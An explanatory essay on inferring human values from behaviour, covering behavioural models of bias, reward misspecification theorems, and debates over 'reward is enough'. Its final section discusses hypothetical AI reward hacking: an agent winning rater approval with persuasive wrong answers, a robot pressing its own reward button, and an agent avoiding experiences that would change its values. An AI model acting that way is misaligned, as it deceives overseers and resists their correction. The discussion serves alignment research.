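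Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find a similar gap in the decision theory that Lewis and Davidson relied on. An agent's preferences can satisfy all the theory's axioms and still fit two sets of beliefs that disagree about which of two events is more likely. They argue that existing alternatives to the theory either require more consistency than real people have or need information that the interpreter could not get from physical facts.

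Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, was less troubled by such gaps. He described an *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. We do this with a chess program when we expect it to protect its queen. Dennett thought the stance was justified by how well it predicts, and he saw no need for a further fact to decide between interpretations that predict equally well. That may be a reasonable view of a chess program, but it leaves Ana's friend, who has to decide what to buy, without a way to choose between such interpretations.

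Evidence about the rest of Ana's life could help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that human values have a rational structure, so we can infer some of them from others. If Ana leaves parties early and refuses late shifts because she wants to be fresh in the morning, the friend has reason to think that she values being rested on ordinary evenings too. This inference assumes that her values fit together, which they may not, since many people guard their sleep and still want cake.

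### Looking inside the agent

An observer could also examine how Ana makes her choices. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers only its policy. *White-box* knowledge includes the steps it goes through to choose an action. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes what those steps mean, such as which part of the agent holds its beliefs and which holds its preferences.

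Many programs produce the same behaviour, and even if we knew the program, we could label its parts in many ways. We could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or call nearly the whole program an "action selector" and apply "preferences" only to a wire that passes information along. The second labelling is the indifferent planner again. To exclude it, we have to assume more about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. Armstrong thinks that with enough such assumptions, only something that is clearly a preference would fit.

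Armstrong and Mindermann write out, as short programs, two procedures that Alice might be following at poker. We can infer her goal from these programs only if we know what their parts mean. How Alice learns might give us some evidence about this. Suppose a number in her program rises when Bob looks confident. It could be her estimate of his cards, or a sign that she thinks he is bluffing. The first reading is more plausible if the number for that kind of behaviour goes up each time he turns out to have had a good hand. A part of the program can also represent something badly. If Alice uses the same component whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, we can call it her model of Bob although its predictions are poor, and say that she is trying and failing to understand him.

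It is less clear that a brain contains a part that corresponds to preferences. One commenter suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from the whole system. Another replied that describing each team in a hockey game as wanting to score makes it easy to explain what happens when the teams change ends, so a learner with no knowledge of people might also find the idea of wanting something useful. Armstrong answered that the idea may be simple only for minds that already understand people as we do, and that researchers should investigate the question empirically.

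His own proposal is to look for what he calls *proto-preferences*, which are situations people imagine together with the labels they give them as better or worse. Commenters pointed out that when you think about what a friend wants, your brain models your friend's preferences, which an observer must not mistake for yours. They added that the observer also has to decide whether a reflex expresses a value, and that neuroscience is not close to reading such things from a brain. Even a perfect scan would not settle Ana's case, since she may label cake as better at eight o'clock and as worse at midnight.

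### Does every assumption build in the answer?

A sceptic could object that this is circular. Once the friend has decided that midnight regret counts and cravings do not, Ana's goal follows, and watching her seems to have added nothing.

This conclusion is hasty, because the same rule gives different results for different people. Suppose Ana's neighbour Dina also eats cake every evening, but orders it at breakfast and never regrets it. By the friend's rule, Dina wants cake. The rule specifies how evidence bears on goals, and we still need the evidence to find out what either woman wants. Scientists also need assumptions to learn from data, although failed predictions can correct their assumptions but not the friend's.

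A better defence is that some of the assumptions are weak and nearly everybody shares them. We need to assume very little to reject the idea that Ana always acts against her own goals or wants to miss trains. This already excludes some of the accounts that would lead a helper to do her the most harm. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and they hope that a few modest assumptions in between would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

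The defence is convincing for absurd accounts of Ana but much weaker for the choice between the cake and wellbeing rewards, because both are consistent with the assumptions everybody shares. People dispute the assumptions that would separate the two, and those assumptions conflict. Regret favours the wellbeing reward, while long familiarity with the choice favours the cake reward. Observers who agree can also be wrong, since people with the same upbringing may share the same prejudices about what counts as weakness.

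Learning the assumptions from people, as Armstrong suggests, does not remove these difficulties. One commenter objected that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the preferences, because people's judgements about each other are also behaviour, with their own mixture of aims and errors. Armstrong agreed, but thought neither task was impossible. He had earlier pointed out that a machine that had learned how people interpret each other could apply this to anyone, whereas learning one person's values would tell it little about another's.

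Another commenter worried that if a machine learned how you now judge what other people want, it would copy your mistakes. If you think that Ana wants cake but would change your mind after learning more about her, the machine would get her wrong too. Armstrong asked what it means to say that someone "actually" has certain values. The commenter tentatively answered that they are the values you would attribute to that person after long reflection and with plenty of information. But this answer gives calm and informed judgements more weight than others, which is itself a normative assumption.

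## Can human mistakes be modelled well enough for inference to work?

To learn Ana's goals from her evenings, an observer has to assume something about the mistakes she makes. Researchers usually express this assumption as a *behavioural model*, which predicts what a person would do under each possible reward function. The observer then picks the reward function under which the model best predicts what Ana did. The simplest models treat mistakes as random noise, others include particular biases such as impatience, and some researchers have tried to learn the biases from data. No model describes a real person exactly, so we also need to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

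### Mistakes as noise

Noisy rationality, the most common behavioural model in IRL, makes better actions exponentially more likely. When there are only two options, the formula used for Ben's varying choices reduces to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/λ))

where Δ is the difference between the two action values and λ is the amount of noise. With λ at 1, a person takes the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is one point better, 88 per cent if it is two points better and 99 per cent if it is five points better. With λ at 10, an advantage of five points raises the figure only to 62 per cent.

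This model works well for someone who occasionally eats the wrong thing, but badly for someone who makes the same mistake every evening. Suppose λ is 1 and the observer is deciding between Ana's two candidate rewards. Under the wellbeing reward, fruit is 0.8 points better once tomorrow is counted, so a noisily rational person would eat cake on 31 per cent of evenings. Under the cake reward, she would eat it on 73 per cent. Each evening of cake therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the cake reward by about 2.4. After ten such evenings the odds are about 5,000 to 1, and after thirty, about 150 billion to 1.

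If Ana has the wellbeing reward, more data only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Assuming more noise doesn't help, because even with unlimited noise Ana would be only as likely to choose cake as fruit, and she always eats cake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what they value.

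The formula does have a principled basis, though not as a description of people. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from rules about how an agent should choose. The main rule is that the odds between two actions should depend only on the difference between their values, and not on what else is available. Suppose fruit is d₁ points better than cake, and cake is d₂ points better than crisps. The odds of fruit against crisps must equal the odds of fruit against cake multiplied by the odds of cake against crisps. If ψ(d) is the odds for a difference of d, then

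ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better actions must also be more likely, only an exponential function satisfies this equation, which gives the noisy-rationality formula. Pitis adds a rule about how much value an agent loses when an option is removed, and this rule produces the bonus for variety that some IRL methods assume.

Pitis points out that the main rule fails when options are similar. Suppose Ben, who eats fruit on 69 per cent of evenings, finds two identical slices of cake instead of one. The rule treats the second slice as a new option and predicts that he will eat fruit on only 53 per cent of evenings. If he sensibly keeps eating fruit on 69 per cent of evenings, an observer who counts three options will infer that fruit is 1.5 points better than cake, when the real figure is 0.8.

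### Modelling a particular mistake

Evans and colleagues replaced some of the noise with mistakes people are known to make. One was false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. Another was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward delayed by d days is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. Unlike a constant discount factor, this rule can make people change their minds as a reward approaches. With k at 1, someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the $100.

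The same rule can produce Ana's broken promises. This happens, for example, if k is 1.5 and she has the wellbeing reward, with cake gaining her one point tonight and losing her two tomorrow evening.

| When Ana compares them | Extra pleasure from cake | Cost of being sluggish | She favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At breakfast, half a day before | 1/1.75 = 0.57 | 2/3.25 = 0.62 | Fruit |
| In the evening | 1 | 2/2.5 = 0.8 | Cake |

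An observer who uses this model can explain the promise and the cake together, without supposing that she was insincere at breakfast.

In the experiments, a simulated agent walked through a small town with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. A *naive* agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, so it sets off for the café by the shortest route and gives in when it passes a doughnut shop. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The inference program calculated how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise were, given the route the agent took.

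In one test, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the inferred preference was for doughnuts and the detour was noise. Under the model of Evans and colleagues, the probability that the agent preferred the café was 59 per cent, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. When the researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54 per cent also thought the agent preferred the café.

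That human result has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better evidence that people explain behaviour in this way. After seeing earlier walks that suggested the agent liked the café, participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of its route. But the model and the human judges could agree and both be wrong, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard. Their model also makes the normative assumption that the agent's real preferences are the ones it would have without discounting.

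### What a good model is worth

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows exactly how the person goes wrong. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, seven of the eight, at some level of severity, made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did.

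This happens because biased behaviour can vary more with the reward than unbiased behaviour does. In one simulation, a car merged into traffic and an observer had to work out which of four rewards its driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the car merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, one who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the observer gained about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

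However, the observer gets this benefit only if it knows the bias. An observer that assumed noisy rationality when the simulated person had a different bias could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off. A noisily rational person would do that only if the distant reward were not much better, so the observer underestimates how much she would value it.

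Approximate models often did much better than this. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong severity gave better inferences than assuming noisy rationality. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming that the person was only noisy. These results are encouraging for anyone trying to model Ana, but they come from simulated people with one bias each.

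### Learning mistakes from data

If we do not know which biases a person has, we could try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a neural network that could represent many different planners. The network was trained on simulated people moving through mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or underconfident, with and without added noise.

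Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that rewards can't be inferred from behaviour alone if the planner can be anything, so the researchers added assumptions. All their methods assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. One method also learned the planner from 7,000 mazes where the person's reward was known, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a planner trained to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

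To score each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned.

| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from mazes with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
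| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But a neural network plans inaccurately, and this reduced the reward substantially. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planning calculation obtained 98 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 87 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

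Better networks could reduce that disadvantage, but they would not remove the problem shown in the last row of the table. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, the method without a rational start predicted 72 per cent of a rational person's actions, against 64 per cent for the method with one. Yet the rewards inferred without a rational start were almost worthless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. An observer therefore cannot check a behavioural model just by seeing how well it predicts behaviour.

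### How wrong can the model be?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Skalse and Abate study what happens when an observer assumes a behavioural model that is slightly wrong.

Let g be the person's real planner, f the observer's model of it, and R* the person's true reward. The observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward R_H that would produce the same policy according to the model:

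f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if, whatever the true reward is, every reward the observer could settle on in this way is close enough to it. The definition also requires that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f gives close enough rewards when it is correct, so that a model does not count as robust because two faults happen to cancel.

There are two natural standards for whether an inferred reward is "close enough" to the true one. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to have the same *policy ordering*, meaning that they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the three most common models of human behaviour still leave the inferred reward close enough.

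- **Perfect rationality** tolerates no misspecification by either standard, except in trivially small environments.
- **Boltzmann rationality**, their name for noisy rationality, tolerates a good deal by the weaker standard. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the real person gives every action some chance and is most likely to take the best one. By the stronger standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value for the amount of noise.
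- **Maximum entropy**, in which the person gets a bonus for varying their choices, also tolerates only a wrong noise setting by the stronger standard. It differs from Boltzmann rationality in that the person takes their own future variation into account.

Suppose Ben chooses the better food on 90 per cent of evenings, no matter how much better it is. The noisy-rationality formula does not fit him, because it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. An observer who uses it with λ at 1 will still correctly identify which food he prefers, but will infer that he always prefers it by 2.2 points.

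Ana does not meet the condition in the second result, because if she has the wellbeing reward, she usually takes the worse action. Inference that assumes noisy rationality can therefore work despite many errors about how random a person's mistakes are, but not when a mistake is the person's usual choice.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An inferred reward that fails these standards might still be good enough in practice, so it would help to measure how wrong it is. Comparing the reward values directly does not work. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot but leaves the ordering of policies the same. A reward function that gives 0.01 only for cake is numerically close to one that gives 0.01 only for fruit, yet the best choice is cake under the first and fruit under the second.

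Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called *STARC*, short for "standardised reward comparison". Their main version has three steps:

1. Remove the differences that cannot affect the policy ordering in this environment. These are potential shaping and any rearrangement of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its average unchanged. From all the rewards that differ only in these ways, choose the one with the smallest length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
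2. Divide that reward by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

If c(R) is the reward chosen in the first step, then for rewards that are not zero after that step

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the inferred reward favours switching from one policy to another, the loss under the true reward (the regret) is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. For some such switch, the loss is at least the same product with a smaller constant, so a large distance always means that following the inferred reward could lead to a large loss.

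The wellbeing reward and the fruit reward from Ben's kitchen are at distance 0 because they differ only by shaping. The wellbeing reward and the cake reward are at distance 1. Compared with cake, each evening of fruit adds 0.8 points to the total under the wellbeing reward and subtracts 1 point under the cake reward, so they rank all policies in opposite orders.

#### Small errors in the observed policy

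Observers usually estimate a policy from a limited number of choices, so their estimate is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a model withstands such errors only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward meets this condition, so both noisy models fail it.

The problem arises when people are almost indifferent between their options. If fruit is 0.01 points better for Ben, he eats it on 50.25 per cent of evenings, and if cake is 0.01 points better, he eats fruit on 49.75 per cent. The two rewards are at distance 1, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns only rewards close to zero, and that such rewards may be unlikely. The practical harm also seems small, because under this model someone who chooses almost at random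 loses little by getting the food they like less.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The result about discount factors is more worrying, because it also affects people who care a great deal. Suppose Ben has a brother, Emil, who feels everything more strongly. Being rested is worth 2 points an evening to Ben and 100 to Emil. Cake is 1 point nicer than fruit for Ben and 89.2 points nicer for Emil. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so for both of them fruit is better by 0.8 points overall:

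- Ben: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- Emil: 0.9 × 100 − 89.2 = 0.8

Both brothers eat fruit on 69 per cent of evenings. An observer knows how much each brother values being rested and wants to infer how much more they enjoy cake than fruit, but thinks their discount factor is 0.91.

| | Ben | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Real advantage of cake in taste | 1 | 89.2 |
| Inferred advantage, assuming 0.91 | 0.91 × 2 − 0.8 = 1.02 | 0.91 × 100 − 0.8 = 90.2 |
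| Fruit's overall advantage by the inferred reward, at the real factor of 0.9 | 1.8 − 1.02 = 0.78 | 90 − 90.2 = −0.2 |
| STARC distance from the true reward | 0 | 1 |

The error makes no difference to what Ben should eat, but a helper who plans for Emil with the inferred reward and the correct discount factor will serve him cake every night, which is the worst possible policy for him. The error of 0.01 in the discount factor was multiplied by 100, and the resulting error of one point was enough to change which of two large, nearly equal considerations was greater.

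Potential shaping explains why this can always happen. Ben's and Emil's rewards differ only by shaping, which does not affect behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At any other factor the shaping terms no longer cancel, and what remains grows with the size of the potential. Skalse and Abate prove that any behavioural model unaffected by shaping has this weakness, however small the error in the discount factor, as long as actions can affect what happens next. No such model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, a distance they regard as very large.

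They prove the same for errors about how the environment works, provided the model depends only on the average reward of each action. The three common models all meet both conditions. Suppose another person values rest at 100 points and also eats fruit on 69 per cent of evenings, but cake leaves him sluggish only 99 times in 100. An observer who thinks cake always makes him sluggish will infer that cake is 89.2 points nicer, but the real figure is 88.3. The observer will again recommend cake, because 89.2 is more than the 89.1 points that avoiding sluggishness is really worth to him.

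These theorems show that inference is not guaranteed to work, but it still can. The observer was right about Ben, and would be right about anyone whose choices are not so finely balanced. The errors can also cancel. If the helper plans for Emil with the same wrong factor of 0.91, it will recommend fruit, because that reproduces his most common choice. But the errors may not cancel when the inferred reward is applied to a new situation, and applying it to new situations is one of the main reasons for inferring it.

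#### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and Skalse and Abate report that it can be catastrophic in some cases. Suppose that, unknown to the observer, Ben's fruit has gone off on half of all evenings. Ben still chooses fruit 69 per cent of the time when he can, so he eats it on about 35 per cent of evenings. The observer thinks Ben could have had fruit every time, and so infers that cake is 0.6 points better for him.

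### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first prove a negative result. It applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recording of such a task and any behavioural model, there could be a person whom the model describes almost exactly but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

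This imaginary person is highly contrived. They have a special tendency to take exactly the actions that happen to be in the recording, and not others that are almost identical. To exclude such people, Hong and colleagues assume *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that a person's choices respond to the reward smoothly and in a consistent direction. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla. With this assumption,

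average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when the choice probabilities depend more sharply on the reward. The limit on the error in the inferred reward falls in proportion to the error in the model.

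The researchers also calculate how large the model's error can be when the discount factor is wrong:

model error ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest size a reward can have, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and real discount factors. This limit can be very loose. For Ben, with two foods, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.91 and 0.9, it comes to about 13, while the actual error is about 0.00004.

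Their experiments gave more direct support. In simulated mazes, simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control had to choose between a distant goal and a safer stopping place nearby. The closer the model was to these people, the more accurate the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were competent would infer the wrong position for the pad. This estimate steadily improved as the researchers made their model more like the real players.

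#### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers in the two rewards. By that measure the observer's estimate for Emil is quite good, since 90.2 is close to 89.2, but it reverses the advice. Skalse and Abate criticise the measure because of such cases. Hong and colleagues chose it because they did not want to assume where the reward would be used, and some environments can magnify a tiny difference between two rewards.

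The two studies also make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which potential shaping usually prevents unless something else restricts the candidates. In Lunar Lander the restriction was severe, because the only unknown was the horizontal position of the pad. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, and they warn that using their guarantee where its conditions fail could produce catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear whether the condition holds in ordinary cases.

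Better models of people probably lead to better inferred rewards when there are few candidate rewards and the person's choices are not finely balanced. Outside those conditions, Skalse and Abate recommend evaluating inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and planning cautiously in case the reward is wrong.

#### Checking a model against real people

To use the guarantee of Hong and colleagues, an observer must know that the model's error is small. But the formula measures this error at the person's true reward, which is what the observer is trying to find out. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew the true reward because they knew where the pad was. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they saw no way around this problem with real people. If they had asked volunteers for their reward functions, they would have had to assume which biases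 affected the answers.

One way to study people's mistakes is to give them a goal and watch how they go wrong, as the Lunar Lander experiment did and as Shah and colleagues did in simulation with known rewards. We could measure Ana's impatience in a game with points and use the result to interpret her choices at supper. That would help if she plans her suppers the way she plays the game, but Shah and colleagues caution that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

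## What does "reward is enough" claim, and does the argument hold?

Every method for inferring Ana's goals has so far assumed that she has a reward function. One possible reason to believe this is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which treats every intelligent creature as a maximiser of reward. If the hypothesis is true, Ana's abilities to plan a meal, talk about it and remember the last one all exist because they help her obtain some reward.

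In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton suggest that we can explain intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, as "subserving the maximisation of reward". They define the agent as only the part that makes decisions, so a squirrel's brain is the agent, and its paws and stomach are part of the environment.

### How a simple reward could produce many abilities

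One reading of the hypothesis is true but uninteresting, because for any behaviour we can write a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour. R_π, for example, gives Ana 1 for whatever she does. We could also reward a machine for every grammatical sentence and then say that reward produced its grammar. "Reward is enough" makes a much stronger claim, that abilities arise as by-products when an agent pursues a reward that does not mention them.

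Their argument runs as follows:

1. The natural world is so complicated that even a simple goal is hard to achieve well.
2. Achieving it well takes many abilities, such as perception, memory and dealing with others.
3. An agent that maximises a simple reward in such a world must therefore have those abilities.

They illustrate this with a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger and a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness.

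| Ability | What the squirrel needs it for | What the robot needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Identifying good nuts | Telling clean utensils from dirty ones |
| Motor control | Collecting nuts | Handling utensils |
| Memory | Finding the nuts it hid | Finding utensils |
| Social intelligence | Bluffing about where its nuts are | Encouraging young children to make less mess |

The squirrel must also plan where to hide its nuts, and the robot needs language to predict messes from conversations.

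Treating abilities as ways to gain reward can explain why an ability exists as well as what it does. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles might eat it, and the consequences of a mistake depend on whether it is walking or swimming. Studying perception only as labelling pictures correctly would miss this. Silver and his co-authors also think the choice of reward matters little. An agent that got one point for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a corporation to collect pebbles.

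The second step of the argument is the most doubtful. Bacteria live in the same world as squirrels and flourish without language or a memory for hiding places, so not everything in a complicated world needs these abilities. A defender could answer that the hypothesis assumes agents of limited capacity, and that a bacterium does as well as its capacity allows. But then the abilities an agent develops depend on its body and capacity as well as on its reward and environment.

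This argument does not explain how to build an intelligent agent. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would in practice develop general intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience it would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward that depended only on winning or losing. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them together. It also discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence, which nobody had formalised satisfactorily. The same algorithm learned quite different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe. The results are impressive, but a board game is much simpler than a squirrel's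 natural environment.

### A claim about abilities, not about goals

The reward-is-enough hypothesis could be true even if Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal can be written as a reward, is false. If Ana has no rate at which she would trade her health for her grandmother's recipes, her goals may not be expressible as a reward, but a machine could still become intelligent by pursuing a reward for collecting pebbles. It is also possible that every goal can be written as a reward but no agent would ever become intelligent by pursuing one.

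This limits what critics of the reward hypothesis can show about intelligence. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that expressing a goal as a reward forces us to compare any two outcomes, even a walk on the beach and breakfast, and rules out some cautious attitudes to risk. They don't reject the hypothesis altogether, but recommend keeping these restrictions in mind when using rewards and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

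Their criticism does make the reward-is-enough hypothesis harder to defend for people. The hypothesis covers natural intelligence too, so if human goals cannot be expressed as a reward, a defender has to say that human abilities serve a reward distinct from those goals, most obviously reproductive success.

### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the argument circular. Its proponents define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares this to a Molière character who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton concedes part of the point in an interview published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), where he says that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent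 "almost by definition".

But the claims that a squirrel needs memory and that a cleaning robot needs language are empirical rather than true by definition, so they could be false. They are hard to test, because if an ability seems useless, a defender can always suggest some reward that it serves. Roitblat cites a criticism of similar reasoning in biology. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice look as if they were designed to hold their decoration, but they exist only because arches leave gaps. Some human abilities may similarly be side effects of others.

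Course slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, describe the 2021 paper as "a thought experiment" about whether reward could provide a single formulation of the problem of intelligence. That seems fair, because the hypothesis suggests where to look for explanations but does not predict which abilities a given agent will develop. The conjecture about trial and error is easier to test, since researchers can build agents that learn this way and see what they learn.

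Roitblat also objects to the conjecture, arguing that rewards select among the things an agent can already do but do not create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, because its designers gave it the rules, the possible moves, a method of searching ahead and a copy of itself to play against.

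Sutton answers in his AIhub interview that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent also needs a model of the world, and the need to obtain reward drives it to build one. On this reading, the example of the mouse no longer counts against the hypothesis, but "enough" means less than it seems to, since most of the work of building an intelligent machine goes into the solution. One reader of Roitblat's essay replied that survival and reproduction are themselves rewards, and that they shaped the structures animals are born with. On that view, reward also produced the bat's sonar, though through evolution and over a very long time.

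### One number for many aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that an agent with a single reward could learn, imitate and develop a basic language. They doubt that a single reward accounts for abilities that require balancing several aims, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. A weighted sum of the aims cannot represent every way of balancing them, and an agent that sees only the sum may adapt slowly when priorities change. For example, a kitchen robot that receives separate scores for cleanliness and quiet can learn about both, and work more quietly as soon as a baby falls asleep. A robot that had seen only the sum of the two scores would have to learn its new priorities from scratch.

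Animals seem to have many aims at once. To regulate salt intake alone, they use separate signals from taste receptors, the gut and detectors of how concentrated the blood is. Some brain regions may put different goods on a common scale, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that the goods' relative values change, because food is worth more to a hungry animal.

However, a changing exchange rate is compatible with a single reward if hunger is part of the state. Cake can be worth 3 points to Ana when she is hungry and 1 when she is full. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) criticises the reward hypothesis on other grounds but accepts that having many drives does not refute it.

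Vamplew and colleagues also admit that an agent with one reward might develop internal signals for several aims. They think evolution did this, since it selected only for reproduction but produced animals that feel hunger and thirst. But they argue that engineers would do better to design the separate signals themselves. This is sensible advice, but it does not rule out that a single reward could produce intelligence.

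Engineers often do combine aims into one number, and somebody has to choose the weights. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), researchers trained AI agents to answer questions by searching for information, using a reward of the form

reward = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. With this weight, a perfect answer always beats a worthless one. But an answer that scores 0.4 after complete retrieval gets 0.65, while an answer that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress gets only 0.6. The researchers' choice of 0.25 decides which of these the agent learns to prefer.

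Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Silver and his co-authors present the collector's growing abilities as good news and do not suggest a reward that would be safe to maximise. This objection is a good reason not to build such a machine, but it is not evidence against the hypothesis. The danger is greatest if the hypothesis is true, because a reward that ignores human welfare could then produce an agent able to overcome human resistance.

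### Does a trained agent seek its reward?

It is natural to assume that an agent trained to collect pebbles will want either pebbles or the reward for collecting them. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward usually does not become the thing a trained agent seeks. He is mainly concerned with *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly after each attempt. In their simplest form, the adjustment to the policy's numerical settings θ is

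change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation. Reward enters only as a multiplier that strengthens whatever led to the action, whether or not the agent thought about reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Turner thinks it would have no motive to do so, because training has strengthened its concern with rubbish and not with the button. If it did start pressing the button, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, although they know the drugs would be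 highly rewarding. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the most reward, but one of their conditions is that the agent tries everything, which no sensible agent in the real world would do.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that an agent that understands the world well will collect more reward by choosing actions for the reward they bring than by simply trying to do the task. Training should therefore favour agents that aim at reward. Even a small difference between the task and the reward could matter. If the people rating an AI's answers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to the right one in one case in twenty, an AI that aims to be right will win their approval 95 per cent of the time, while one that aims at approval could win it every time.

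Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that an agent may come to care about the task early on, while the task and the reward still coincide. Once it understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. But he claimed only that a trained agent will not *necessarily* seek reward, which seems right. The arguments on each side describe possible results of training, and which one occurs probably depends on the method and the tasks. Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model would affect his argument in ways he had not analysed.

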